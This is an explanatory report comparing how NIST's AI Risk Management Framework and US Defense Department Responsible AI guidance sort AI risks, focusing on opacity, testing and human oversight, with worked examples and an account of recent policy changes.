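# How published risk-management frameworks classify AI risks: opacity, testing and oversight

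## What are AI risk-management frameworks, and why do they sort risks into categories?

An AI risk-management framework is a published document on how to identify, assess and treat the risks of the AI systems an organisation builds or uses. The best-known one in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size in any sector. The US Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, has its own guidance, called Responsible AI (RAI), spread over several documents.

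NIST sorts AI risks under seven properties of a trustworthy system, such as "valid and reliable", and the Defense Department sorts them under five ethical principles. Many of the risks that they treat as distinctive of AI also fall into three groups that cut across those headings. People may be unable to understand the system adequately (opacity), test it adequately (testing), or supervise it well enough to notice a problem and correct or stop the system (oversight). These groups are an interpretation of the documents, and neither NIST nor the Defense Department uses them as official headings. The AI RMF, for example, discusses opacity in several chapters.

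### Risk, framework and taxonomy

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk more narrowly than everyday speech does, as the likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences. A frequent nuisance and a rare disaster can therefore carry a similar risk. The consequences can be good or bad, though most risk management deals with the bad ones. These include harm to people who are neither customers nor users, and to communities, society and the environment, so a company's own potential losses are only part of the risk.

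In a restaurant kitchen, the risk from raw chicken is the chance that a customer falls ill, combined with how ill that customer would be. A food-safety manual that explains how to look for such dangers, judge them and deal with them is a risk-management framework. A taxonomy sorts risks into named categories by a stated principle. A food-safety manual often contains one that sorts dangers by what gets into the food: germs, chemicals such as cleaning fluid, and foreign objects such as broken glass.

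*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes between hazard, risk and threat, which the AI literature tends to use interchangeably. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as raw chicken. Risk also takes into account how probable and how severe that harm is. Threat is a security term for an event that could expose, corrupt or block access to a system.

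Risk assessment is one part of risk management. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) divides it into identification, which means finding the hazards, and analysis, which means estimating how likely and how severe each one is. Categories are mainly useful for identification. After the assessment, the organisation decides what to do about each risk. Some risk nearly always remains after it has acted, and this is called residual risk. NIST warns that trying to eliminate every negative risk can be counterproductive because it wastes effort needed for the worst ones. NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will accept.

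Ordinary software has risk guidance too, and NIST acknowledges that AI shares some of its risks, including those to privacy, energy use and the security of the underlying code and hardware. The case for separate AI guidance is based on the differences. AI systems may learn from data that change over time, sometimes sharply, which can affect how a system works in ways that are hard to understand. The systems and their surroundings are also often so complex that people struggle to detect failures and respond to them. Steimers and Schneider, whose work the *Overview* summarises, similarly named unpredictability and opacity as risks that traditional software risk management does not handle well.

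### What the categories are for

A list of categories first of all prompts people to consider risks they would otherwise overlook. When asked what could go wrong with a system, an engineer will probably describe a malfunction and a lawyer a lawsuit, and the headings lead each of them to consider other kinds of risk. The Defense Department gives this as the purpose of the questions in its *Defense AI Guide on Risk* (DAGR), which are meant to "promote risk thought" and are not criteria for approving or rejecting a system.

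Categories can also show which risks a field has neglected. In 2024 Slattery and colleagues published the AI Risk Repository, a database of 777 risks drawn from 43 existing taxonomies, including NIST's. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, the database is especially useful for spotting subjects that get little attention, such as the welfare of AI systems. But a set of categories only prompts people to consider the risks it covers. The Defense Department cautions that the descriptions in DAGR may leave out some concerns, and it makes the decision-maker responsible for catching them.

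Nobody can answer every question about a large AI system, so categories also help managers divide the work among specialists. Under DAGR, for example, a data scientist might examine bias in the data in detail, while the commander would make sure that somebody had dealt with it, without needing to master the technical details. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) built the same idea into its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of assessments and software tools for AI projects. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* explains that the toolkit matches each question to the people best placed to answer it, so the programme manager does not have to know everything or chase experts for answers. The toolkit also records who is responsible, who is accountable, and who only needs to hear the result.

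Shared categories also let people compare systems, or at least talk about them in the same words. NIST wanted to give organisations a common language to use internally, with one another, with customers and with the public. It has the same aim for narrower subjects, such as attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It released a draft taxonomy of these in November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the NIST bulletin announcing the draft, describes the common language as groundwork for later standards and practice guides.

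Organizations that use the same terms may still measure different things. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness, and that the company developing a system may use different measures from the company deploying it. Two suppliers can both report good results under "reliable" after testing different things. A buyer can compare the headings in their reports to see which subjects each supplier has considered, but has to examine what each one tested to learn which system is better.

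### Causes, harms and weaknesses in control

A risk category can describe a cause, a harm or a weakness in control, meaning a gap in the ability to find or fix a fault. For a bank that uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan, "biased data" is a cause, since the model learned from records that give a distorted picture of some applicants. "Wrongful denial of credit" is a harm, and "nobody can check the output" is a weakness in the bank's control.

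In a kitchen, a fridge that runs too warm is a cause, a sick customer is a harm, and a fridge with no thermometer is a weakness in control. The missing thermometer doesn't make anyone ill by itself, but it keeps the cook from noticing that the fridge has warmed up, so the cook serves spoiled chicken.

Researchers have built taxonomies on the first two principles, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) describes several. Yampolskiy (2016) sorted risks by cause, according to whether a human or an AI was the source, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Shelby and colleagues (2023) sorted by type of harm. The AI Risk Repository uses both principles, classifying risks once by cause and again by subject area. Other schemes mix the principles in a single list. A widely used taxonomy from the AI company DeepMind (Weidinger and colleagues, 2022) lists "malicious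 use", which is a way that harm comes about, alongside "misinformation", which is closer to the harm itself.

NIST also mixes causes, harms and weaknesses in control. An appendix to the AI RMF lists fourteen ways in which AI risks are new or greater than those of traditional software. Training data that misrepresent the setting where the system will be used are a cause, and the environmental impact of heavy computing is a harm. "Increased opacity", underdeveloped testing standards and difficulty in deciding what to test are weaknesses in control. NIST does not label these differences, which is reasonable in a list meant as a reminder. But it makes the items hard to score against one another, since one problem can appear three times, as its cause, as its effect and as the reason nobody caught it.

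Opacity, poor testing and poor oversight belong mostly with the weaknesses in control, which make other risks harder to find or correct. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has those qualities. Poor testing leaves faults undetected before anyone relies on the system, and poor oversight lets them go on doing damage afterwards.

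The same biased data can do more harm when a model is opaque. Suppose biased data lead the bank's model to wrongly refuse 200 of 10,000 applicants in a year. If loan officers can see why the model refused each person, and on review they reverse 150 of the wrongful refusals, 50 people end up without a loan they should have had. If the officers cannot see the reasons and let every refusal stand, 200 people do.

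The bank whose officers cannot see the reasons also does not know that the figure is 200. An applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it, so the bank's repayment records do not show the mistake. The bank can describe the harm but cannot estimate its likelihood, and NIST defines risk in terms of both.

A system that nobody understands is not necessarily dangerous. NIST says that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low. How much a weakness in control matters depends on the harm the system could do. NIST's example of a system that may need no human oversight is a model that improves video compression, where a mistake might reduce picture quality. Leaving a model that recommends medical treatment unsupervised would be a serious matter.

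The sorting is imperfect. Opacity can cause harm directly. A person who cannot find out why the bank said no loses a practical way to contest the decision, and NIST observes that transparency is often necessary for redress. Human supervision can also cause harm. NIST notes that in some perceptual tasks, a person and an AI system working together can reach more biased decisions than either would alone, so adding a human supervisor may introduce a new error.

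### How the two sets of guidance came about

The Defense Department acted first, adopting five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* credits them to the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body that spent 15 months developing them.

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary risk-management framework within two years. The relevant section of the US Code, *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), calls for common definitions of terms such as explainability, safety and bias, and bars NIST from requiring particular products. After a formal request for information, three large workshops and two public drafts, NIST released AI RMF 1.0 on 26 January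 2023, a few weeks after the two-year deadline.

Over the same period, the Defense Department turned its principles into instructions. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) October 2026 review for Congress, reports that a May 2021 memorandum set six priorities for Responsible AI and a 2022 plan divided them into 64 pieces of work. One product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the CDAO released on 14 November 2023, with DAGR as its resource for identifying risks. The CDAO drew on the AI RMF to build the toolkit, and the department also aligned DAGR with the AI RMF. Where the defence documents and NIST agree about what counts as an AI risk, they do so partly because the department borrowed from NIST, so their agreement is not two independent findings.

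Nearly all of this guidance is voluntary. The Act requires NIST to write a framework but does not require any company to use it. CDAO's release announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes the toolkit as a "voluntary process", and the Defense Department calls DAGR a voluntary guide that does not replace any regulation or mandatory guidance. The five ethical principles have a firmer status because the department applies them to all its AI, in combat and outside it. Although the AI RMF is voluntary, NIST tells organisations to follow the laws and sector requirements that already apply to them.

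Both sets of guidance are now changing. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), under its newer name, issued an AI strategy that puts speed of adoption first, and ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF, according to a notice above the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, NIST is also working the term "super intelligence" into its communications, which is why some of its newest pages have "SI" where older ones have "AI". NIST is still revising the framework itself, and version 1.0 remains the current edition.

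## How does the NIST framework sort AI risks?

Version 1.0 of the AI RMF covers AI risks in three places rather than in a single catalogue. The main text describes seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, and neglecting any of them makes harm more likely or more severe. Appendix B lists fourteen ways AI is riskier than ordinary software. Appendix C discusses how people and AI systems work together, including human oversight. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) that lists twelve more risks.

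### The seven characteristics

NIST takes many of its definitions from international standards. In outline, a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is there to do, and goes on doing it without failure under the expected conditions
- safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised users, and it withstands or recovers from unexpected events
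- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means for their purpose
- privacy-enhanced: it respects people's control over their identity and personal information
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its developers and users have dealt with discrimination and other harmful bias.

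The NIST framework lists qualities to aim for, so a reader has to infer the risks by considering how a system could fall short of each one. For a bank's loan model, the risks under "privacy-enhanced" would include leaking an applicant's income and inferring from spending records that the applicant is ill. Under "fair", NIST points out that a system can give balanced predictions across groups and still be unfair, for instance because people with disabilities cannot use it.

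NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows that characteristic as the base for the others. A loan model that cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones is useless to the bank, even if it protects borrowers' data well. NIST defines validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, so evidence that a model works for mortgages would not validate it for credit cards.

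In the same diagram, "accountable and transparent" is a tall box alongside the others because it relates to all of them. Someone checking whether the loan model is fair needs to know what data it learned from. An applicant who was wrongly refused may need to know who decided to use the model, and how they decided, to get the refusal corrected. NIST includes both kinds of information in transparency and says that accountability presupposes transparency.

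Improving one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI can make another worse, so an organisation cannot simply work through them in turn. NIST's examples include conflicts between interpretability and privacy, and between interpretability and accuracy. Techniques that protect privacy can also reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which can then affect fairness.

Suppose the bank's opaque model wrongly refuses 200 applicants a year, and none of those refusals are reversed. The bank can replace it with a simpler model that wrongly refuses 260 but shows its reasons. If loan officers reverse three-quarters of the simpler model's wrongful refusals, 65 people go without a loan they should have had, and the simpler model does less harm despite being less accurate. If they reverse only a tenth, 234 people go without, and the opaque model is the better choice. The two models do equal harm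 when officers reverse about 23% of the simpler model's wrongful refusals.

Even with those figures, the bank has to decide how much staff time it is worth using to reduce wrongful refusals. NIST says that such analysis can reveal a tradeoff and its size, but that the choice depends on the values at stake, and that organisations should make it openly and be able to justify it. NIST sets no weights or minimum scores, but it describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which is a reason not to average the seven scores into one.

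Of the three groups, only opacity has its own headings in the NIST framework, "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable". Testing has no heading because organisations use it to find out whether a system has any of the seven characteristics. Oversight has no heading either, but NIST includes it under others. Under "safe", for example, NIST recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour.

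### Appendix B: fourteen differences from ordinary software

Appendix B is more concrete. NIST lists its fourteen risks without sub-headings, so the groups in this table are an interpretation.

| Group | Risk, in short |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Greater opacity, and concerns about whether results can be reproduced |
| Testing, by name | Underdeveloped testing standards, and documentation that falls short of traditional engineering in all but the simplest cases |
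| Testing, by name | Difficulty in testing regularly, or in deciding what to test |
| Testing, by subject | Difficulty in predicting how large pre-trained models will fail |
| Testing, by subject | Inability to predict or detect side effects beyond statistical measures |
| Oversight | No entry |
| Data | Data that misrepresent the setting of use, contain harmful bias, or have no known correct answers to check against |
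| Data | Dependence on training data, which are often large and complex |
| Data | Datasets that are out of date or detached from their original context |
| Model and training | Changes during training, intended or not, that fundamentally alter performance |
| Model and training | Scale and complexity, with billions or even trillions of decision points |
| Model and training | Pre-trained models that add statistical uncertainty and complicate bias management, scientific validity and reproducibility |
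| Upkeep | More frequent maintenance as the data or the task changes |
| Privacy | A greater ability to combine data about people |
| Environment | The computing needed for development, and its effect on the planet |

The NIST framework has one entry on opacity and none on oversight. Two entries mention testing explicitly, and two more describe problems that testers face. One of these concerns pre-trained models, which a developer trains on a broad collection of data and other organisations then adapt. Large pre-trained models can have emergent properties, which are behaviours that appear at scale without anyone having designed them. Testers can hardly write tests for failures that nobody has imagined. The other entry concerns side effects, which pose a similar problem because a statistical measure such as an error rate covers only the outcomes that somebody chose to count.

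Some entries could be classified differently. Poor documentation also makes a system more opaque, and a lack of known correct answers makes testing harder. Another reader might therefore count two or three opacity risks and five or six testing risks. There would still be no oversight risks, because no entry mentions anyone supervising the system.

The counts are also a poor guide to how much NIST cares about each subject. Opacity gets half a line in Appendix B, but two of the seven characteristics address it. The chapter on measuring risk also lists it, under the name "inscrutability", among the obstacles to measurement.

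Appendix B ends with a shorter list of gaps in earlier guidance. That guidance could not adequately manage harmful bias, address the risks of generative AI, or fully cover attacks on machine-learning systems. It also dealt poorly with AI from outside suppliers and with systems used for purposes other than the one they were trained for. The list does not include opacity, testing or oversight.

### Appendix C: people and AI systems

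NIST discusses oversight in Appendix C rather than Appendix B. The separation makes some sense, because Appendix B compares two kinds of software, while oversight depends largely on how an organisation arranges its staff. An AI system might make a decision alone, pass it to a human expert, or provide an opinion to the person who decides. NIST wants organisations to define the human role clearly in each case.

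The appendix raises three further issues. People bring their own biases to building and using AI, and opacity can make those biases worse. Combining a person with an AI system can amplify bias, but it can also improve performance. People also interpret the same output or explanation differently, which makes it hard to decide what a supervisor should see.

NIST says all these matters "merit further consideration and research", which is more tentative than calling them risks. It says researchers need to study how much power and incentive people have to challenge an AI system's output. It also suggests collecting data on how often and why people overrule deployed systems.

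An organisation that used only Appendix B as its checklist would therefore not be prompted to ask whether anyone can stop the system. That prompt appears in the framework's main set of recommended outcomes, which NIST groups under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One outcome under Map is that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight.

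### How NIST arrived at this scheme

NIST started with a more orderly arrangement. NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), a draft dated 15 October 2021, divided twelve characteristics into three classes according to how someone could judge them:

- Technical attributes were accuracy, reliability, robustness, and resilience or security. NIST thought that an automated process could measure these, at least in principle, without much human input.
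- Socio-technical attributes were explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias. These required human judgement.
- Guiding principles were fairness, accountability and transparency. They rested on social values and depended so much on context that nobody could measure them consistently across fields.

The draft's classes indicated what sort of evidence an organisation should expect. Engineers could specify a maximum error rate in a requirements document, but they could not determine by measurement what a society regards as fair. The classes overlapped, however. The draft acknowledged that people have to choose the technical measures and their thresholds, so the technical class also involved judgement. It also put bias and fairness in different classes, while stating that the absence of harmful bias is arguably necessary for fairness.

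The draft already had no separate category for oversight. NIST compared the draft's classes with three existing lists, including the European Union's ethics guidelines, whose first principle is "human agency and oversight". NIST matched that principle to the guiding principles class as a whole, but none of the three principles in that class was about supervising a system.

Two months later, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) referred readers to the draft taxonomy for technical and socio-technical risks. It also discussed unlikely events with very severe consequences for society, which the taxonomy had left out, and mentioned the need to ensure the "alignment" of increasingly powerful systems, which roughly means making them pursue the goals people intend. In version 1.0, NIST dropped the passage on alignment. It tells organisations to safely stop developing and deploying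 a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks.

NIST published the first full draft on 17 March 2022 and a second on 18 August. The first kept the three classes. In comments titled *AI Risk Management Framework Initial Draft*, the Defense Department's Joint AI Center recommended a longer list of possible harms, including harm to the environment, to national security and to an organisation's mission. It warned that a narrow set of examples "may inadvertently bias the Map function", the part of the framework in which an organisation identifies its risks. The concern is reasonable, since assessors who see only examples of harm to consumers may look mainly for similar harms.

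The centre also considered a failed mission a harm in itself. A military system that cannot do its job damages the organisation relying on it. NIST later had a similar reason for treating "valid and reliable" as the base.

The final text met some of these requests. NIST lists organisations, the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, but does not name national security as a category of harm. The centre had also asked how existing software and cybersecurity frameworks fell short. NIST answers that question in Appendix B, although other commenters may have asked it too.

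The draft said that the general public was the group most likely to experience AI's effects directly. The DoD Joint AI Center objected that this was untrue of military systems, whose success or failure would mainly affect operators and combat troops. NIST kept the sentence in version 1.0 but changed the word "adverse" to "negative".

NIST dropped the three classes. It now describes every characteristic as socio-technical, and it has combined the original twelve into seven. For example, accuracy and robustness became part of "valid and reliable", and fairness was grouped with the management of bias. NIST also changed some definitions. In 2021, a reliable model was one whose output did not shift with small changes in its input and which was free from measurement bias. In 2023, it became one that performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The newer definition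 suits a whole system in use, but it is less specific about what to measure.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the AI RMF to a particular technology, sector or use. NIST released the Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024, according to the framework's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes it as covering twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, with more than 200 suggested actions. The twelve are:

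- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information or capabilities, meaning help with making or obtaining such weapons
- confabulation, meaning false content that a system presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenisation, the second of which means outputs that are too uniform
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying too heavily on a system or treating it as a person
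- information integrity, which covers misleading content and its spread
- information security, which covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that AI makes easier
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning problems with data, models or other parts from outside suppliers.

Most entries in the profile's list are things that can go wrong, while the seven characteristics are qualities a system should have. This makes the profile easier to use in a meeting. A hospital considering a chatbot can get a more definite answer by asking whether it could confabulate a dose than by asking whether it is valid and reliable. However, the list is tied to one technology. Confabulation is a central problem for a chatbot, but the term is a poor fit for a mistake by a model that only sorts loan applications into two groups.

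The two lists do not match one to one. A confabulated dose, for example, makes the chatbot less valid, and also unsafe if a nurse relies on that dose. The profile uses more than one principle to sort risks. Its list includes a harm (environmental impact), a route to harm (help with making a weapon) and a weakness in control (poor information about a supplier's components).

The list of twelve risks covers oversight at least partly, because it includes over-reliance, and people who rely too heavily on a system supervise it poorly. It covers opacity by including components whose origins a buyer cannot trace. It does not include testing, although an organisation would need to test its chatbot to find out how often it confabulates.

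### The revision and the new vocabulary

In version 1.0 of the framework, NIST promised a formal review no later than 2028 and set out a numbering system for updates. Major revisions change the first number (to 2.0, for example) and minor ones change the second (to 1.1).

Before that review was due, the White House used its AI Action Plan to order the removal of references to climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The notice in the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) gives no release date for the revised version.

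The instruction would affect some parts of the framework more than others. Version 1.0 has an entire category of outcomes on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, which is an obvious candidate for removal. The framework discusses the environmental effects of heavy computing without singling out climate change, which leaves NIST some room for interpretation. NIST's description of the fairness characteristic includes "equity", though the instruction does not name bias or fairness. Misinformation is covered mainly in the Generative AI Profile, under "information integrity", but NIST's notice refers only to the AI RMF itself.

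On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. Dhiman reports that people outside NIST have also proposed a profile for AI agents, which act with some independence and use other software as tools.

NIST's vocabulary has changed more quickly than its framework. The term "super intelligence" comes from a White House executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which covers the official communications of federal agencies in general. Superintelligence ordinarily means AI that far exceeds human abilities. But the attorney Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* the day after the order that, for now, the new term has the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, so even a simple loan model counts as "super intelligence". The order does not require agencies to rewrite older documents or change the wording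 of statutes.

NIST soon began using the new term in its work on risk. In October, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) listed super intelligence beside cybersecurity and privacy as a field of technology risk. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) used "SI incidents" for attacks on these systems and for harm from their misuse or malfunction. The framework has kept its name so far. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST updated the day after the order, still lists it as the AI Risk Management Framework.

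## How does US defence guidance sort AI risks?

The Defense Department sorts AI risks by its five ethical principles, by the area a risk affects and by which risks to treat first. The last two methods are in DAGR. In January 2026 the department redefined "responsible AI" without formally withdrawing any of the three.

### The five principles

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, quoted much of the principles' wording in a 2022 paper. In outline:

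- responsible: staff will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI
- equitable: the department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias"
- traceable: the relevant staff will have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit
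- reliable: each system will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life
- governable: systems will fulfil their intended functions, and people will be able to "disengage or deactivate" any that behave in unintended ways.

The principles "traceable", "reliable" and "governable" correspond closely to opacity, testing and oversight respectively, but each is narrower than the corresponding risk group. "Traceable" covers only the department's own "relevant personnel", while opacity can also affect outsiders. For example, if a targeting system wrongly flags a family's house, the family may need to know why, but the principle does not entitle them to an answer.

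The "Reliable" principle requires testing within the uses that the department has defined. If a system's defined use is finding vehicles in desert photographs, tests on desert photographs satisfy the principle, but they reveal little about how the system would perform on forest photographs.

The "governable" principle requires a way to switch a system off, which helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and has the authority to act. The "responsible" principle partly addresses this by holding people accountable for how they use the system.

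"Responsible" also applies to the decision whether to deploy a system. CSET's example is a commander who deploys an autonomous vehicle where it could accidentally escalate a conflict, even if the vehicle does nothing aggressive. Sending it could still be a mistake even if it passed every test, was easy to understand and had a working off switch.

"Equitable" concerns unintended bias, which is a fault in the system itself rather than a weakness in control. The word "unintended" matters because some bias is useful to a military. CSET describes a system rightly biased towards recognising one region's woodland camouflage, which would need adjusting if the military moved it to a region with different patterns.

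### How the principles compare with NIST's terms

CSET compared the five principles with the characteristics in NIST's August 2022 draft. It recommended that the department adopt or adapt NIST's vocabulary for everything except "responsible" and "traceable".

| Defense Department | Closest NIST term | CSET's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliability | Use NIST's narrower definition |
| Governable | Safe | Replace with "safe" |
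| Equitable | Managing bias | Use NIST's term |
| Responsible | Accountability | Keep the department's term |
| Traceable | Transparency | Keep the department's term, and list transparency separately |
| Implied at best | Accuracy, robustness, explainability, interpretability, privacy | Add NIST's terms |

CSET argued mainly that engineers need terms that each stand for one idea. The department's term "reliable" combines safety, security and effectiveness, which take different skills to check. Checking security may require experts in hacking, for example, while a safety test might examine what a system does when it loses communications.

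The combined term also leaves out consistency over time, which is what NIST means by reliability. A system that recognises 99.99% of mobile missile carriers misses 1 in 10,000. If its performance falls to 98%, it misses 200 in 10,000, and in CSET's example it might mistake them for passenger buses.

The department's terms did not include robustness, the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances. CSET considered this a serious gap for an organisation whose enemies will look for conditions in which its systems fail. It was less concerned that the principles do not name security and resilience separately, because the department already had processes for both.

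CSET also wanted the department to separate explainability from interpretability, as NIST does. A junior operator under fire needs to know what an output means, but may not need an explanation of the algorithm. A commander with a day to decide may want that explanation to question the system's assumptions. If the department required only "understanding", a developer could build the kind that the user doesn't need.

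If the department had replaced "governable" with "safe", it would have lost its only heading devoted mainly to controlling a system in use, because NIST mentions shutting a system down as just one of several approaches to safety.

CSET kept "responsible" and "traceable" because the department has authority over its staff, whereas NIST can only advise. The department can require operators to understand a system before they use it, so traceability depends not only on documentation but also on training and on who is qualified to use each system.

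The Department of Defense kept all five principles. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* lists them alongside NIST's seven characteristics and tells assessors to consider both sets together. The word "reliable" appears in both sets, with a different meaning in each.

### STOPES and DISARM

Organisations often analyse their surroundings under four headings: political, economic, social and technological. DAGR adds operational and sustainability factors to make STOPES. The examples in this table are for a system that looks for missile carriers in drone photographs.

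| Factor | What it covers, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Community, income, education, race and ethnicity, employment, public perceptions | Local people come to fear any drone overhead |
| Technological | The effects of technology that fails, works incorrectly or is compromised | The system mistakes a bus for a missile carrier |
| Operational | Military operations, internal processes, reputation, law, ethics, human-machine interaction | An analyst accepts the system's mistakes without checking |
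| Political | Government policy, legislation, international relations | An ally objects to the system |
| Economic | Funding, purchasing, labour costs and skills, markets | The supplier cannot hire enough engineers |
| Sustainability | Climate, environment, energy use, social responsibility, human security | Running the system takes too much power |

Opacity, testing and oversight are not among the six factors. Of the three, oversight is the easiest to place, because the operational factor includes human-machine interaction and the feedback it produces. But that factor is so broad that an assessor could list several operational risks without considering whether anyone can stop the system.

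Opacity and poor testing are harder to classify because STOPES mostly sorts problems by the area they affect. Suppose the military attacks the bus. The strike kills civilians, damages the department's reputation and strains relations with an ally, so it has social, operational and political consequences. Better testing might have prevented all three. An assessor who lists only the consequences might never record the lack of testing. Listing it under all three factors would count it three times, which matters because DAGR's scoring method adds up the risks within each factor.

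STOPES includes some causes of trouble as well as areas affected. Its economic factors, for instance, include a shortage of funding, which is more often a cause than a result. DAGR also spreads supply-chain risks across several factors. For example, it puts insecure software from a supplier under technological factors and a supplier's poor performance under economic ones.

DISARM ranks risks in the order they should be treated: data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. Data come first because mistakes in collecting, cleaning and labelling them undermine the later work. Suppose labellers confused buses with missile carriers in a tenth of a set of photographs. A system that identified every vehicle correctly would score only 90% when tested against those labels, and a system that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score higher.

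DISARM has no layer named after opacity, testing or oversight. Judging by the layers' names, oversight fits best under accountability and testing under model operation. Opacity could come under data, if nobody knows where the photographs came from, or under accountability, if nobody can reconstruct a decision. Leaving all testing until the last layer would be a mistake, because data need checking too, as the example of the wrong labels shows. DAGR partly guards against this by telling assessors to return to the lower layers throughout a system's life.

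DAGR also warns that risk can pass between systems. If route-planning software relies on the photograph system to avoid missile carriers, any risk that remains in the photograph system affects the routes.

### What the generative AI toolkit added

Starting with data is difficult when an outside company has trained the model, as with many generative AI systems, because the department cannot clean or relabel the company's data. In December 2024 the CDAO released a version of its Responsible AI Toolkit for generative AI. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), this version keeps the structure and much of the content of the 2023 toolkit, and adds 33 tools and new or modified questions about risks specific to generative AI.

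One addition is a prescreening guide that helps a project's leaders decide whether generative AI is the right technology for the job. STOPES and DISARM are most useful once somebody has proposed a particular system. The guide prompts people to consider earlier whether a simpler tool would do, which could avoid some risks altogether.

### The January 2026 strategy

In the Department of War memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" force. In a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", he rejected "utopian idealism" in favour of "hard-nosed realism". Until then, according to GAO, Responsible AI had meant putting the five principles into practice so that people could trust the department's systems.

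Hegseth's section instead covers objectivity and freedom from suppliers' restrictions. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he associates such tuning with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a primary criterion for buying models. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to include standard wording that permits "any lawful use".

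The five principles describe qualities of a system and duties of the people using it. Hegseth's two requirements concern which models the department buys and on what terms. A model could meet both requirements and still be opaque, poorly tested and unsupervised. He does not mention the five principles in the memorandum.

Hegseth deals with testing in a separate passage on "blockers", where he wants to remove obstacles in data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". For testing, this could mean running tests sooner or dropping tests that cause delay. The phrase "other policies that inhibit" suggests that he regards at least some testing rules as obstacles in themselves. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute.

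He also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a naval officer's study of how the services buy AI, describes the memorandum as a shift "from principles to timelines". It reports that security authorisation alone routinely takes three to six months or longer. To meet the 30-day target, the services would have to do this work much faster, accept one another's approvals, or skip some of it.

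### Which guidance is still in force

Hegseth ordered that existing AI guidance be aligned with the memorandum, but he set no deadline and did not cancel any document by name. The White House has since replaced one earlier memorandum and ordered changes to another policy.

| Guidance | Status |
|---|---|
| The five principles (2020), and the 2021 memorandum and 2022 plan for applying them | Still the basis of Responsible AI in GAO's October 2026 account |
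| Responsible AI Toolkit and DAGR | Voluntary from the start; the January memorandum does not cancel them |
| Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | Applies until an update replaces it; President Trump ordered one in June 2026 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, from the Biden administration | Rescinded in June 2026 |
| The January 2026 strategy | In force |

The principles are therefore in force but open to revision. GAO reports that the CDAO's policy branch plans to write new AI policy or adjust existing policy. The Responsible AI division has few people to contribute to this work, having filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Since August 2025, the CDAO has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.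 Hegseth later told the under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board, so the same official supervises the office that writes the guidance and is responsible for the board that can waive much of it.

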